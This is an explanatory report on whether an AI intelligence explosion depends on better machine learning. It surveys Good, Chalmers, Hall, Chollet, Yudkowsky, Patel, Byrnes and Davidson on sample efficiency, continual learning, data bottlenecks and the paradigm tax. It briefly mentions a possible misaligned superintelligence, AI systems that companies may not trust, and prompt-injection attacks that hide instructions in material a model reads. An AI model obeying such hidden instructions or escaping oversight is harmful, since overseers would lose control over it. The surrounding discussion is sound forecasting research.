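# Does an AI intelligence explosion depend on progress in machine learning?

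## What an intelligence explosion is and how today's AI systems learn

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that each round of improvement comes faster than the last. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it now matters in practice because AI companies are handing a growing share of their own research to the systems they build. Those systems rely on machine learning, which means they pick up skills from examples and practice instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. They need far more data than a person does, and they mostly stop learning once their developers release them. Some researchers infer that no explosion can begin until machines learn better. Others expect current methods to be good enough to start the loop, which would then produce better ones. A third group thinks that even excellent learners would have to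 wait for slow practice in the real world.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

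The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the step that makes the argument repeat. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a second machine more intelligent than anything people could design. Because people designed the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Chalmers then set out the argument's premises: there will be AI of at least human level; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, prevents it. The argument depends most on the last premise, because a sequence of ever better machines can still level off if the improvements shrink. For example,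 gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20.

The argument so far also leaves open how fast the process would go. Chalmers treats that as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, so they speed up too. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole endless series (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the series at some point. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might get cleverer at a steady pace, or faster without getting cleverer. People now usually use "intelligence explosion" to imply some of both.

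Learning was part of the idea of an intelligence explosion from the start. Three years before his famous 1965 paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested building a machine with a partly random, brain-like network and the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby. People would train the machine much as they train a baby, through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. Only then would they teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The explosion would therefore follow the training, which Good assumed would work. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but Chalmers notes that by 1965 he had moved the date to 2000. Good also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it.

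### The modern form of the loop

Good's version began with a single machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, but the current version can begin gradually, with less capable systems. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was current, describes how. Researchers delegate a few tasks to their current model, which makes the next model a little easier to build. The next model can handle harder tasks, so the researchers delegate more, and the model after that arrives sooner. If nothing blocks the process, AI systems end up doing all the work, and they may have sped up the field a great deal before that point.

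The loop looks powerful because an automated researcher can be copied. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one automated researcher can run a great many copies at once. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that thousands of people now work at the frontier and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The people behind that warning include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They argue that the loop could compress years of progress into months. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development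 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a company's account of its own work, divides AI research and development into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). By the company's account, its model Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for.

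Two related terms are distinct from "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems that are in turn better at building AI. It may or may not accelerate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey of the field, adds that repeatedly optimising a system does not qualify by itself, because the gains have to strengthen the capacity to make further gains. It finds experiments in which this happens in limited settings, but none that establishes reliable acceleration. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and data alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. It gets most of the attention because each round of improvement can begin without waiting for new factories.

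### How a current model learns

A current AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train the model in stages, adjusting the weights until it produces useful outputs.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real one more probable. For leading models, it repeats this over tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site. The resulting network has broad knowledge but no particular habit of doing what a user asks.

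Next, developers train the network in the same way on worked examples, written by experts, of the tasks the model should perform. Companies pay for these examples by the hour. An essay on data bottlenecks by the research organisation Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training material. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

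Reinforcement learning comes last, though in practice the stages overlap. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program or a grader scores them, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more probable. One common method uses hundreds or thousands of attempts for a single task. Companies build practice environments for this training, some of them from real software that the model must learn to replicate. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reinforce, so it first learns from expert examples, which raise its chance of success above zero.

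After training, the developer normally freezes the weights, so the network doesn't change as people use it. One reason is that a huge number of people use the same network, which the company has tested, and a network that kept changing would need repeated testing. The other is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. Developers do collect new data and train new versions, so experience can still affect the weights, but only in batches and when the company decides to train again.

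### Four terms for what machines lack or have

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In a common example, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions. The gap looks larger for language. Forethought estimates that models learn from five to six orders of magnitude more text than a person processes in a lifetime.

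Sample efficiency is separate from generalisation, which is how well learning carries over to new settings. Someone who learned to drive in a small car can drive a rented van through a foreign town on the first day. Forethought suspects that weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation go together in AI, since both show up as poor performance where data is scarce. The essay also distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network that has learned only chess is no use at Go, but AlphaZero, a learning method that masters chess, also masters Go when it can practise Go. Evidence that today's models generalise poorly therefore does not show how widely a new learning method could be applied.

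Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. After six months, a new employee knows which client hates phone calls and which spreadsheet contains the error, and she still has the skills she arrived with. Today's models mostly do not learn this way, because their weights are frozen. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's suggestion that if models learned on the job as people do, pooling the experience of all the copies at work in the economy might produce an intelligence explosion with no further progress in algorithms.

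Models do have in-context learning, which means they can pick up a task from material in the current input without any change to their weights. If a user pastes a firm's two-page style guide above a draft letter, the model will follow it, but it won't have the firm's rules in a new session without the guide. Forethought judges in-context learning much more sample-efficient and flexible than training a network from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to continue for as long. Software can save notes and add them to the next session's input, which extends in-context learning without changing the network. How far this can go matters a good deal to whether today's methods are enough.

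### Compute, data and algorithms

AI improves through three inputs, which are compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train models, run them and do experiments. Data is what the models learn from. Forethought splits it into quantity (more of the same kind), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills that were missing, such as operating a factory machine). Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. The Transformer, the network design behind all current leading models, was an advance in algorithms.

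The inputs can substitute for one another. A better algorithm or cleaner data may make it possible to match last year's performance with a tenth of the compute. Both kinds of saving are usually called software progress, and forecasts of a software intelligence explosion mostly extend its past trend. That trend combines gains from algorithms with gains from data, but this report's question requires separating them. Forethought, whose own forecasts rest on such trends, concedes that a large fraction of the measured gains may come from better data. Reinforcement learning makes the separation harder because it uses compute to produce successful attempts and then trains on them, in effect turning compute into data. A model can therefore improve a great deal in a year while the underlying learning method becomes hardly more efficient.

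In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed, so a company would not have the compute to keep multiplying its training data. Most of the gains would therefore have to come from better algorithms and higher-quality data.

### What "prerequisite" could mean

In one sense, the claim that an intelligence explosion needs progress in machine learning is true almost by definition. If a learning system builds a better learning system, that is progress in machine learning, so a loop of such steps includes it. AI systems could also help by designing faster chips or by rewriting code so that the same training runs in less time. Still, it would be strange for AI to keep getting more capable without any advance in how it learns or what it learns from. Read this way, the claim doesn't identify anything that has to happen before an explosion can begin.

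The dispute is about two stronger claims. The first is that learning methods must become much better before the loop can start. Forethought's proposed starting point is AI-human parity, when a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. The claim is then that systems that learn as inefficiently as today's cannot reach parity. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the companies' plan as automating AI research first and leaving the automated researchers to solve sample efficiency, and asks whether systems without human-level sample efficiency could do this. A commenter on Forethought's essay doubted it, arguing that good research depends on a sense of which ideas are promising, and that researchers have to renew that sense from few examples as the field advances. Anthropic describes a similar scenario, which it considers possible but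 unlikely, in which more compute and data do not produce good judgement and the field needs a new idea on the scale of the Transformer.

The other disputed claim is that, even if the loop starts, the speed of learning limits how fast it can run. Suppose each round takes six months of research and then three months for the new system to learn what it needs. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the round shrinks from nine months to 3.6, which is two and a half times faster overall, and no amount of further help with the research can bring it below three. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the time needed to go once around the loop as neglected and pivotal. Someone can accept this limit and still think that present methods are enough to start the loop. Forethought holds a similar view, that slow learning would delay a software intelligence explosion, probably without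 doubling its length, and would not stop it from accelerating. Whether that is right depends on how much the three months of learning can shrink. Better learning methods might shorten them from one round to the next, but not by much if the new system has to practise on things that happen at their own pace, such as a sales quarter or a clinical trial.

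## The view that machines must first learn better

The claim that an intelligence explosion has to wait for better learning rests on an argument about research. It has four steps:

1. Research means mastering things that nobody has yet written down.
2. Current AI systems master things by training on masses of existing examples.
3. So current systems cannot carry research far beyond what people already know.
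4. So the loop of AI improving AI stalls until machines learn better.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. If a textbook already explained why a new training method fails at large scale, researchers could read the explanation. A team that tries the method may have four expensive training runs to learn from, and there is no archive of ten thousand similar failures to study.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is a fair description of pre-training. But step 3 follows only if current systems have no other way to master anything, and they have two others, in-context learning and reinforcement learning. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that in-context learning is too shallow for serious research, and that reinforcement learning, which is practice against a score, is too narrow.

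Step 4 also assumes that AI systems using the old learning method would have to go far beyond existing knowledge to find a better one. But they might speed up research a good deal by combining known ideas, cleaning up data and running the obvious experiments, and that might be enough. Someone can therefore accept step 3 and still expect the loop to start.

Supporters of the argument differ over what machines lack. Some say it is continual learning, others generalisation, and others the ability to build up new concepts without a teacher.

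### Hall on learning ability and speed

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether a learning machine could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers thought not, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". For half a century they had watched learning programs improve for a while and then stop. Programs that learned from experience could not go beyond a predefined area, while more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they also stopped improving.

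Hall distinguished learning ability from processor speed. He assumed that hardware would keep improving at its historical rate, so that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It would get through a lifetime's learning and intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But speeding up a mind doesn't necessarily let it learn anything it couldn't learn before. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, yet Hall observed that they will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, so a thousandfold increase in speed would not help them. By the same reasoning, the speed explosion that Chalmers described could leave machines with the same limits on what they can learn.

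A mind that can build its equal can't necessarily build its superior. People might create a human-level AI, which might create another, and so on, without any of them surpassing the first. Hall used "universality" to mean the level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and he asked whether any mind has reached it.

One argument against universality is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias lets it learn from few examples but limits the kinds of pattern it can find, while a weak one requires too many examples to be practical, so any usable learner would be limited. Hall replied that this may be true of individuals but not of science. A single scientist can get stuck in the wrong assumptions, but others hold different ones, and eventually someone's assumptions fit the problem, as Alfred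 Wegener's did when he proposed continental drift. Hall saw no upper limit to what the scientific community could learn. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, because engineers who can build one human-level mind can build a community of them.

Hall also concluded that it would start slowly. He thought the average human mind might fall just short of universality, so the feedback could become unlimited only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. His case for this threshold is thin, because it rests on the typical IQ of scientists, and he admitted that IQ tests measure skills that go along with innovation rather than innovation itself.

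Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But in January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that language models had taken over software engineering, although they still could not learn continually. This doesn't refute Hall's idea of a threshold, but it shows that systems can become useful for building AI while they still have a serious gap in how they learn.

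### How much experience intelligence needs

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with short replies, quotes Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain research. Hawkins argued that an intelligence explosion will never happen because intelligence depends on experience and training as well as on brain size and algorithms. He held that machines would need training in each field of expertise, which takes time. The collection's reply is that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies at once and pass each copy's lessons to all the others almost instantly.

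That reply assumes the ability in dispute, because copies with frozen weights have no lasting lessons to pool and would need continual learning on a huge scale. The reply therefore counters the claim that machines can never learn quickly, but it depends on their first gaining the ability to do so, as this view holds.

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader version of the objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that all intelligence is specialised. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. In his view, the mind, body and environment have to develop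 together, and the environment is currently the bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion thesis, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with a simple learner, Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next flip will be heads:

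(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing, as the theorem requires. But the real world has patterns, so some learners do better than others across a wide range of problems. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A program with that figure built in predicts as well as possible from the first flip. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to catch up, but it can also learn the odds for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the other program never will. A person is a more general learner than either. If the flips repeated a cycle of one head and two tails, a person would notice the cycle, while the rule would only settle on a one-third chance of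 heads.

The example counters the claim that general intelligence is impossible, because one learner can be more general than another without being completely general. It also shows a drawback of generality, since Laplace's rule needs to collect data that the specialised program doesn't need.

Yudkowsky granted that every general learner needs some experience, but he objected to the inference that it must need enough to slow everything down. If an AI needs three days to master an octopus's body, he argued, the delay hardly matters. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days it far surpassed the best human players, who could learn from a vast record of past games. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

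AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can learn quickly, but not that it can learn from few examples, because it played an enormous number of games in those three days. It could play so many because the rules of Go are exact and a computer can tell at once who has won. Under those conditions, a learner that needs a great deal of data can still learn fast. AI research only partly meets these conditions. A computer can check within minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design still works at full scale may take a full-scale training run.

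Yudkowsky's argument about the environment was stronger. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. Chollet's claim implies almost no speed-up, which is hard to believe.

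Hawkins and Chollet both thought that an intelligence explosion would not happen, so neither held that it would start only once machines learn better. But their objection leads to that view if we assume that machines could eventually learn from much less experience.

### Patel and Sutskever on what current models lack

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than a hundred hours he had spent building language model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level but would improve with practice, whereas the models did not.

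Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by playing a note, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thought that users of language models were in the same position as the teacher because they could teach only through written instructions.

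Patel considered two ways around the problem. Software can summarise a session and carry the summary forward, but he found that summaries left out things that mattered. A coding assistant would undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary didn't include the reason for the change. A developer can also use reinforcement learning, but that would mean building a separate practice environment for each part of a job. Patel's human editors became very good without such environments, by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

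He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Once it could, he expected rapid change because copies of the AI would pool their experience.

This argument is about ordinary work more than AI research. Patel did not claim that systems need continual learning to automate research, and in the same post he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he added that companies' efforts to train skills into models make little sense if a human-like learner is close. He still left that question open in June 2026, so he treats the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck but does not say it prevents the loop from starting.

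In a 2025 reply to Patel, which Mowshowitz reproduced, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but doubted that its absence was the main obstacle in most work. In software engineering, he wrote, AI systems usually failed because they were bad at carrying a task through or were confused. He also thought that human and machine learning differed in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does much the same, though machines are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. If Greenblatt is right, steady improvement could close the gap without any single discovery.

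Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious problem, according to the publication Transformer. In a November 2025 interview on Patel's podcast, he also pointed to a different weakness: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Either problem could remain after the other was solved. For example, a model could update its weights every night and still draw the wrong lessons from the day.

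Weak generalisation may be a more serious problem for the argument about research than frozen weights. Regular retraining can partly make up for frozen weights, but it won't help much if the model cannot work out what a few surprising results imply for the next experiment. Sutskever's remark doesn't settle whether people will find a better method or AI systems will find one despite generalising badly.

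### Byrnes and the strict claim

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes comes closest to defending all four steps in print. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation produced impressive abilities quickly, but he thinks it is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. He does not expect reinforcement learning, other kinds of data or additional software to take language models to superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He also does not expect language models to discover the method that replaces them, but thinks they will help human researchers as search engines and programming libraries already do.

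Byrnes's main evidence that a better learning method exists is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially one brain design and without worked examples. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes is confident that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do the same. He also argues that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome.

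The brain shows that a much better learner is possible, but not that today's AI systems are unable to find one. A simple method can also be very hard to discover, as Byrnes himself says in reply to the objection that someone would have found it by now. He compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture whose proof, if there is one, might look elegant in hindsight. He states his belief about the limits of language models, the point that matters most, but says he won't argue for it in the post. He allows that he could be wrong and expects the answer to become clear quite soon.

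### Why the wait could end suddenly

Someone can think that current AI learns too badly and still expect rapid progress later. Byrnes expects a long wait, probably 5 to 25 years, and then a very abrupt change. Once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to human-level intelligence, he thinks it will reach superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He estimates that this last stage will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027*, which extrapolates from language models, puts the same stage at millions of person-years.

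He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied to improving AI / difficulty of improving it

Forecasters who expect language models to drive an explosion generally assume that progress is hard and getting harder, but that AI labour increases effort even faster. If effort grows a hundredfold and difficulty tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall when someone finds the right learning method. If it falls to a tenth, progress becomes ten times as fast with no extra effort.

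Most of this rise would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because people would still be doing the work of improving AI. Byrnes expects AI systems to start improving AI only near the end, shortening an already short period. He thinks better learning would come before this feedback loop and cause most of the rise that people usually expect from the loop.

Byrnes argues that progress would not level off once the new systems matched people. He compares them to AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Developers could also enlarge a human-level learner, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes considers an objection in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that developers would use these advantages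 earlier to make up for weaknesses in the system, so progress would be gradual. He replies that gradual progress requires some ingredient that developers can supply only slowly. He cannot think of one that would let the new systems do impressive things and yet keep them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

The time a new system needs to learn is an obvious candidate. Byrnes guesses that training to adult human level would take a couple of weeks, because the method would need little computing power and be easy to spread across many chips. He thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough. The case for a sudden rise depends heavily on these estimates, which rest on views about how the brain computes that he defends elsewhere.

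A calculation in Greenblatt's reply to Patel supports part of this view. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If machines could learn as efficiently as the best human learners while using a similar amount of computation, the hardware for vastly superhuman AI would already exist. For this reason, Greenblatt doubted that both conditions would hold at once. Machines might still need more examples than people do to learn the same thing, or they might match people only by using far more computation on each example. In the second case, the new method could arrive suddenly and still take time to produce its benefits.

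Patel and Byrnes also disagree about how much warning there would be. Patel expects people to see the change coming, because companies have an incentive to release each innovation quickly and so would release flawed early versions of continual learning. Byrnes expects the new systems to look unimpressive beside language models until shortly before they overtake everything. Because training would be so cheap, their developers would hardly need early revenue and might reach superintelligence before releasing a product.

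## The view that today's learning methods are enough to start

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion soon agree that current AI systems learn badly. They think companies can still automate AI research by giving the systems enormous amounts of training data about it, and that the automated researchers will then find better ways to learn. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, they and the skeptics broadly agree that AI still needs new discoveries before it can match people's general abilities. They expect those discoveries to come quickly once AI is doing the research, while the skeptics expect them to take perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 or more.

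Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the faster story in detail. Its author, Tom Davidson, is a senior research fellow there and previously worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Why AI research suits data-hungry systems

A system that needs far more examples than a person does can still master a field where examples are plentiful, and AI research as people do it today is such a field. Davidson lists millions of human-written posts about machine learning, billions of lines of code, and a large stock of practice environments that companies have built from real software.

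AI companies also do AI research, so they can watch their systems fail at it and work out why. Suppose a model keeps misjudging whether a training run will succeed when it sees only the first half. The company has records of thousands of old runs, including how each one ended. It can have the model write long analyses of the first half of each record, keep the analyses that reached the right answer, and train the next model on those. Experts who could check the analyses work in the same building. Few other industries could make a correction like this in a week.

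A company can spread the cost of all this training over many copies of a model. No one would spend $200 million teaching a single engineer to debug large training runs, but if teaching a model cost that much, it would come to $2,000 per copy across 100,000 copies. Even Patel accepts, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that spreading the cost this way might let data-hungry AI automate white-collar work and possibly AI research.

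### Three phases and a milestone

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three phases, which would overlap somewhat:

1. Scaling: companies carry on much as they do now, with more compute and more data, until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. Software intelligence explosion: AI systems inside a data centre get better at AI research very rapidly, while their skill at distant tasks may improve much more slowly.
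3. Broad deployment: AI systems learn thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

The shift from scaling to the explosion comes at AI-human parity, when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. The human researchers have no AI developed after 2020. Because the AI systems might progress faster at first and then stall, Davidson compares the two groups over one year's worth of progress at the 2020 to 2025 pace. He does not ask which group the company would rather dismiss, because the answer would also depend on whether the company trusted its AI systems.

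A real company at parity would use both groups, and they would help each other. People could leave all the execution to AI systems and spend ten times as long on deciding what to do, much as a research manager gets more done with a team of 30 than alone. Davidson guesses that the combined research labour might be worth ten times that of the human researchers alone. Progress would not go ten times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. He attributes about half of research progress to labour, which gives a speed-up in software progress of

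10^0.5 ≈ 3

Davidson estimates that AI progress as a whole would become about twice as fast. This fits a simple model in which software and extra compute now contribute equally, software progress becomes three times as fast, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. He calls these numbers very rough and expects the true figures to be a little lower, because researchers will have made the easiest discoveries by then.

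Parity compares totals, so AI systems could reach it while still being much worse at learning than people. Davidson considers the objection that some parts of AI research have hardly any data, so AI systems would seem to need human-level sample efficiency to automate them. He replies that in practice people would keep doing those parts, and that in a company without people, the AI systems would get by with constant checking, extensive testing and very long reasoning. This would slow them down badly, but they could make up for it elsewhere because they are so numerous and fast.

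If he is right, the argument that research means mastering what nobody has written down does not rule out parity, because AI systems can be poor at that part of research if they are good enough at the rest. This works only if speed in one part can make up for weakness in another. Writing code ten times faster can compensate for slow debugging, but it may not compensate for choosing the wrong experiments, because the company would run ten times as many experiments and learn little from them.

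### Whether data will hold up the start

Davidson's title is about an explosion that has already begun. He is much less confident that AI companies will reach that point quickly, and says he has not focused on this earlier phase. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data on how good researchers decide what to try next. Reinforcement learning would help more if practice on some research tasks improved performance on others, but so far this generalisation seems limited. If that continues, companies may have to create data for most parts of a large and varied workflow, by recording researchers' screens or building many practice environments. Davidson concludes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

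Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that a lack of data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the data needed to teach these skills does not exist, he argues, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Experimental design and research judgement matter a great deal to a software intelligence explosion, but some of his other examples, such as manufacturing chips, matter little because it would run on roughly the chips that already exist.

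Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies, has faced a version of this problem. Some of its environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Building them requires people who are very good at such attacks, and Peter McIntyre, who runs the company, says there are only so many to hire. He warned Transformer that anyone who tries to expand too fast will "just produce slop". Davidson answers in the same article that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and have every reason to spend more, so he expects the market to solve the problem.

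Spending on data should work fairly well for skills that an expert can demonstrate and a grader can score, but it will work less well for skills that experts cannot explain. Still, if companies can reach parity by spending another three years and tens of billions of dollars on data, then today's methods are enough, though expensive. Better learning is a prerequisite only if companies cannot get some necessary skill at any price they would pay.

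A reader commenting on an Epoch AI newsletter expects AI companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom practice environments by the time they automate AI research. Partly because of the effort involved, the reader doubts that software alone could then drive an intelligence explosion. If a system needed that much custom material to match people, it may need much more to surpass them, and human experts would be less and less able to provide it. Davidson takes this problem seriously and identifies two ways it would slow an explosion.

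### The paradigm tax

AI systems at parity would get much of their skill from what people have written about current techniques. Once they invent new techniques, that writing becomes less useful. Davidson calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

Suppose the automated researchers find a replacement for the Transformer that cuts the compute needed for training by 30%. They know the Transformer from tutorials, answers to beginners' questions and thousands of projects in which people used and debugged it. They have only five papers about the replacement, all of which they wrote themselves. They can explain how it works, but when a training run goes wrong they try fixes that only work for the Transformer, and their research slows to half its usual speed.

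The company now has three options. It can accept the slower research. It can have its AI systems write a large and varied collection of worked examples, faulty programs and exercises for the new design, and train on that, which might take a month and use compute that would otherwise go to experiments. Or it can keep the Transformer and give up the 30% saving. In each case, progress is slower than if its systems could have understood the new design from the five papers.

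Current models learned the Transformer from millions of examples of its use, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If the company added a few new papers to the next model's training data, they would be a poor substitute for such examples. Davidson adds that models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing, and that training on purely artificial data often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human work. Inventing a technique also takes less understanding than mastering it. He points out that people now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

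Human researchers are also less effective with new techniques at first, because they have little experience with them. Davidson expects AI systems to eventually become much better than people at learning new techniques, because they could read everything about one and practise it across thousands of copies at once. In the meantime, companies could reduce AI systems' disadvantage with new techniques by improving training methods, artificial data or in-context learning.

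He is less clear about how long the tax would last. In his summary, every new paradigm arrives without a body of writing and so brings a similar handicap. In the main text, the tax disappears once learning methods are good enough to master ideas that people never wrote about. The two accounts are consistent if the tax recurs until AI systems learn that well. But by then they would have largely solved sample efficiency, so the question is whether they can solve it while the tax still applies.

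Davidson accepts that AI systems might fall back below human level on the techniques they invent. That would threaten the loop if it relied on AI alone, but he does not expect people to become obsolete until fairly deep into the explosion. Until then, human researchers could help with whatever the systems failed to grasp. The loop would run more slowly, at least for a while, because it would again depend on how fast people work.

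### The human-quality ceiling

The other slowdown concerns the quality of training data. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that a company could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate falls below this ceiling, and one by a future superintelligence would be above it. Past improvements have mostly moved data up towards the ceiling, as companies filtered out bad text, made more of the good text and replaced casual workers with qualified experts.

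A company can build a practice environment from an existing database program by hiding the program's code and asking a model to write a program that does the same thing. The company can then check the model's work by sending the same million queries to both programs and comparing the results. If the company instead wants to teach a model to write a better database program than any that exists, it has no original to use for comparison. Somebody has to decide what "better" means, choose a target that is difficult but possible, and write tests that a fast but unreliable program will fail.

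Demonstrations also get more expensive above the ceiling. Below it, a company can pay an expert to record how she designs an experiment. Above it, an AI system has to produce a better design than any it saw in training. It might draft 100 plans, criticise them all and try out the best few. The company then trains a new model to produce a plan of that standard on its first attempt, and the new model can repeat the process from a higher starting point. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It creates training data by giving models more time to think, but drafting 100 plans uses compute, which is scarce when the number of chips is fixed.

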